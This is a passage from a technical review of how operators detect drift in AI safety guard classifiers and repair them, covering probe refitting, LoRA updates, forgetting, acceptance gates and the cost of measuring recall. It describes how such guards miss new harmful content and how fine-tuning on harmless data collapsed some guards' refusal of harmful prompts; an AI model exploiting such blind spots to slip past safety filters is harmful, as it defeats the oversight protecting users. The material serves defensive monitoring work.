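In a separate detection test, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs with drift, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also gave 14 false alarms in 90 runs without drift. A KS monitor on the guard's ordinary scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4%, but with no false alarms. An operator can therefore keep a simple monitor and use the probes only for the repair.

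Refitted probes passed the gate in 79 episodes, 64 of them after the first audit. The median number of labels used was 600, half for the audit and half for the gate. Passing did not always mean that the repair had helped. Recall rose in 44 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median change of 1.4 percentage points. The gate checks only that recall is close to its old level, so new probes could pass because the old ones were already almost good enough.

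In a second run, the only limit on labels was the available data. This time 87 episodes passed and 13 never did, even with 1,800 to 3,700 labels. In those 13, the median change in recall was zero when the audit grew from 300 labels to the maximum. Recall was still rising in two, but more labels of the same kind would probably not have helped most of the 13.

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard for one of the 13, a disinformation episode. Training on 480 labelled items took about six minutes on one GPU, and they repeated it with five random seeds. They tested every version on 2,820 items, requiring recall of at least 76.1% and a false-positive rate of at most 6.9%.

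| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 76.4% | 4.7% | Yes |
| Original guard, refitted probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Fine-tuned guard | 80% to 85% | 6.5% to 8.5% | 1 run of 5 |
| Fine-tuned guard, refitted probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | 5 runs of 5 |

Fine-tuning raised recall but made the guard flag too many harmless items, and refitting the probes corrected this. However, the original guard also passed this larger test, even without probes. The results show that fine-tuning and refitting work well together, but not that this guard needed fine-tuning.

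All the drift was artificial, with one category at a time arriving on a fixed schedule. The full process ran on only one guard and one dataset. Both datasets consist of single exchanges in English.

### Updating some of the weights

When the internal state does not separate the new content well enough, the operator has to change the weights that produce that state. LoRA is a common way to do this while training only a few weights. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them.

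*DriftGuard* uses LoRA to update a small toxicity classifier whenever any of several drift measures passes its limit. In one test, a classifier trained on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset had to classify newer ones. The measure of general language change, the classifier's average toxicity score and its uncertainty all stayed below their limits. Three measures passed theirs: the share of attacks on identity groups, the average severity of those attacks, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed. All three rely on labels, so monitoring without labels would not have started an update.

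Each update used 800 examples, chosen mainly from the classifier's likely mistakes. The target mix was 35% toxic comments with low scores, 25% identity attacks the classifier might miss, 25% harmless comments with high scores, and 15% comments with uncertain scores. Choosing these examples requires labels for the whole pool, so the method needs more than 800 labels. In a second test, on deliberately difficult hate speech from the DynaHate dataset, the pool had 3,000 labelled comments, half of them reserved for setting a new threshold.

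The paper reports recall, accuracy and the share of comments that were toxic but missed, which together imply the false-positive rates in the table.

| Test | Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Not updated | 84.5% | 21.5% |
| Civil Comments | Updated | 87.8% | 21.1% |
| DynaHate | Not updated | 71.1% | 63% |
| DynaHate | Updated | 85.2% | 71% |

Only the updated classifiers got a threshold chosen on the new data, so these gains mix recalibration with retraining. On Civil Comments, recall rose while the false-positive rate stayed about the same, so the ranking improved. On DynaHate, neither the old nor the updated classifier would be usable, and the update raised both recall and the false-positive rate. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, moving the old classifier's threshold to match the updated one's 71% false-positive rate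 would have raised recall to about 78%, which is roughly half of the reported gain.

*DriftGuard* also reports higher recall from this mix than from 800 random examples balanced between toxic and harmless comments. But the comparison is unreliable on Civil Comments, because the published figures imply that toxic comments made up 50% of the test set for the mix and 33% for the random examples.

The main danger of changing shared weights is that the guard loses abilities it already had. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. The test had only 20 harmful prompts. The training data was also unrelated to classifying harm, so a normal update should do less damage. Still, an operator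 who tested only on ordinary harmless traffic would not have noticed these drops.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes a way to limit forgetting. The developer trains a separate expert model for each new threat, freezes the existing experts, and updates only the router, which assigns each item to an expert. The existing experts keep their abilities because they are frozen, but the updated router could start sending familiar threats to the wrong expert.

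Forgetting may be less of a problem for some guards. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated one guard on ten kinds of attack in turn, and the guard blocked 98% of attacks on average. However, the paper tested each update on the attack the guard had just learned, so this figure is weak evidence that the guard still caught the earlier ones.

Full retraining needs far more data. Ovalle and colleagues trained Iris Content Guard on 60,361 records labelled by a panel of language models and another 106,978 scored by a larger classifier. The panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Retraining every week on the detector's own labels takes much less work but is unlikely to handle a sudden change.

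### Testing a repair before using it

Every repair should pass the same test before it goes live, even if it is only a new threshold or a reworded prompt:

1. Set aside labelled items from recent traffic before starting the repair.
2. Measure recall and the false-positive rate on them, separately for each category of harm.
3. Run the old and new versions on labelled items from older traffic, and look for categories in which the new version does worse.
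4. Accept the repair only if it meets the requirements on recent traffic without a meaningful loss on older traffic.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard that its developers update mainly by rewriting its policy, adds a precaution to the first step. The developers keep near-identical prompts together, along with prompts from the same attack campaign, so that each group is either all in the data used to develop the repair or all in the test data. Otherwise a repair could pass the test by recognising one template. To reduce the labelling people must do, they have a stronger model judge real conversations without seeing the guard's decision. People then check the cases where the model and the guard disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

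Small tests often lead to wrong decisions. In Sandoval and Topcu's fine-tuning experiment, one gate of 300 items contained only 47 unsafe ones. The original guard with refitted probes caught 35 of them, one too few to pass. If its true recall was 78.4%, as on the larger test set, it would fail such a gate by chance about a third of the time. A guard with a true recall of 71%, about 5 points too low, would pass about a quarter of the time.

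The standard should also stay fixed from one repair to the next. Sandoval and Topcu simulated several new categories in a row and used the result of each accepted repair as the standard for the next one. With a tolerance of 5 points, four repairs could each pass the gate and together lower recall by up to 20 points.

### What it costs to verify recall

Measuring recall requires harmful items, and at a base rate of 0.1%, finding 100 of them means labeling about 100,000 randomly chosen items. At 30 seconds per label, that takes over 800 hours. If the detector catches 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall is still about 83% to 94%. Getting an interval this narrow for each of 14 equally common categories would take about 1.4 million labels.

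Sampling by score reduces this cost but leaves recall uncertain if many harmful items score low. Collected or invented attacks can also serve as test items, but recall on them may differ from recall on real traffic.

Finding out whether a new version is better than the old one takes far fewer labels than measuring the recall of either, because the operator has to label only the items on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 500 of 100,000 requests. The new version alone flags 300 of these, including 20 harmful ones, and the old version alone flags the other 200, including 5 harmful ones. The new version therefore catches 15 more harmful requests and raises 85 more false alarms. If about 100 of the 100,000 requests are harmful, recall has risen by about 15 percentage points. The operator still can't calculate either version's recall from these 500 labels, because both versions may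 miss the same attacks.

### When to move to the next repair

An operator should consider changes other than adjusting the threshold when the ROC curve for an important segment does not reach the required recall within the false-positive budget. If the confidence interval for recall includes the required level, the operator should collect more labels first.

If the policy has changed and the guard accepts prompts, the natural next step is to try a new prompt. The new prompt has failed if verdicts stay the same after the operator adds or deletes a rule, or if the scores are too clustered to meet the false-positive budget. If the policy is unchanged and attackers have found a new wording, the operator can go straight to a new probe.

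A probe is worth trying whenever the operator can read the internal state and has a few hundred labels for the new content. If recall is still rising as the audit grows, more labels may be enough. If recall has levelled off below the requirement, as in most of the 13 episodes that never passed, the operator should confirm the failure on a larger test set and then fine-tune part of the model. After fine-tuning, the operator has to refit the probe and reset the threshold, because the old ones were fitted to the model's old weights.

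Full retraining makes sense when partial updates keep failing the check on older traffic, or when a new policy has made many of the old training labels wrong. A new category of harm may also require it if smaller updates fail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor looks for such categories by searching for groups of conversations unlike earlier ones. Staff then decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change or noise before anyone updates the guard. Until the new detector is ready, the operator can lower the old one's threshold for the affected segment and send the extra flags to reviewers.

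Once separate thresholds fail, customers who receive only scores from a vendor have to add a second detector or switch to another guard.
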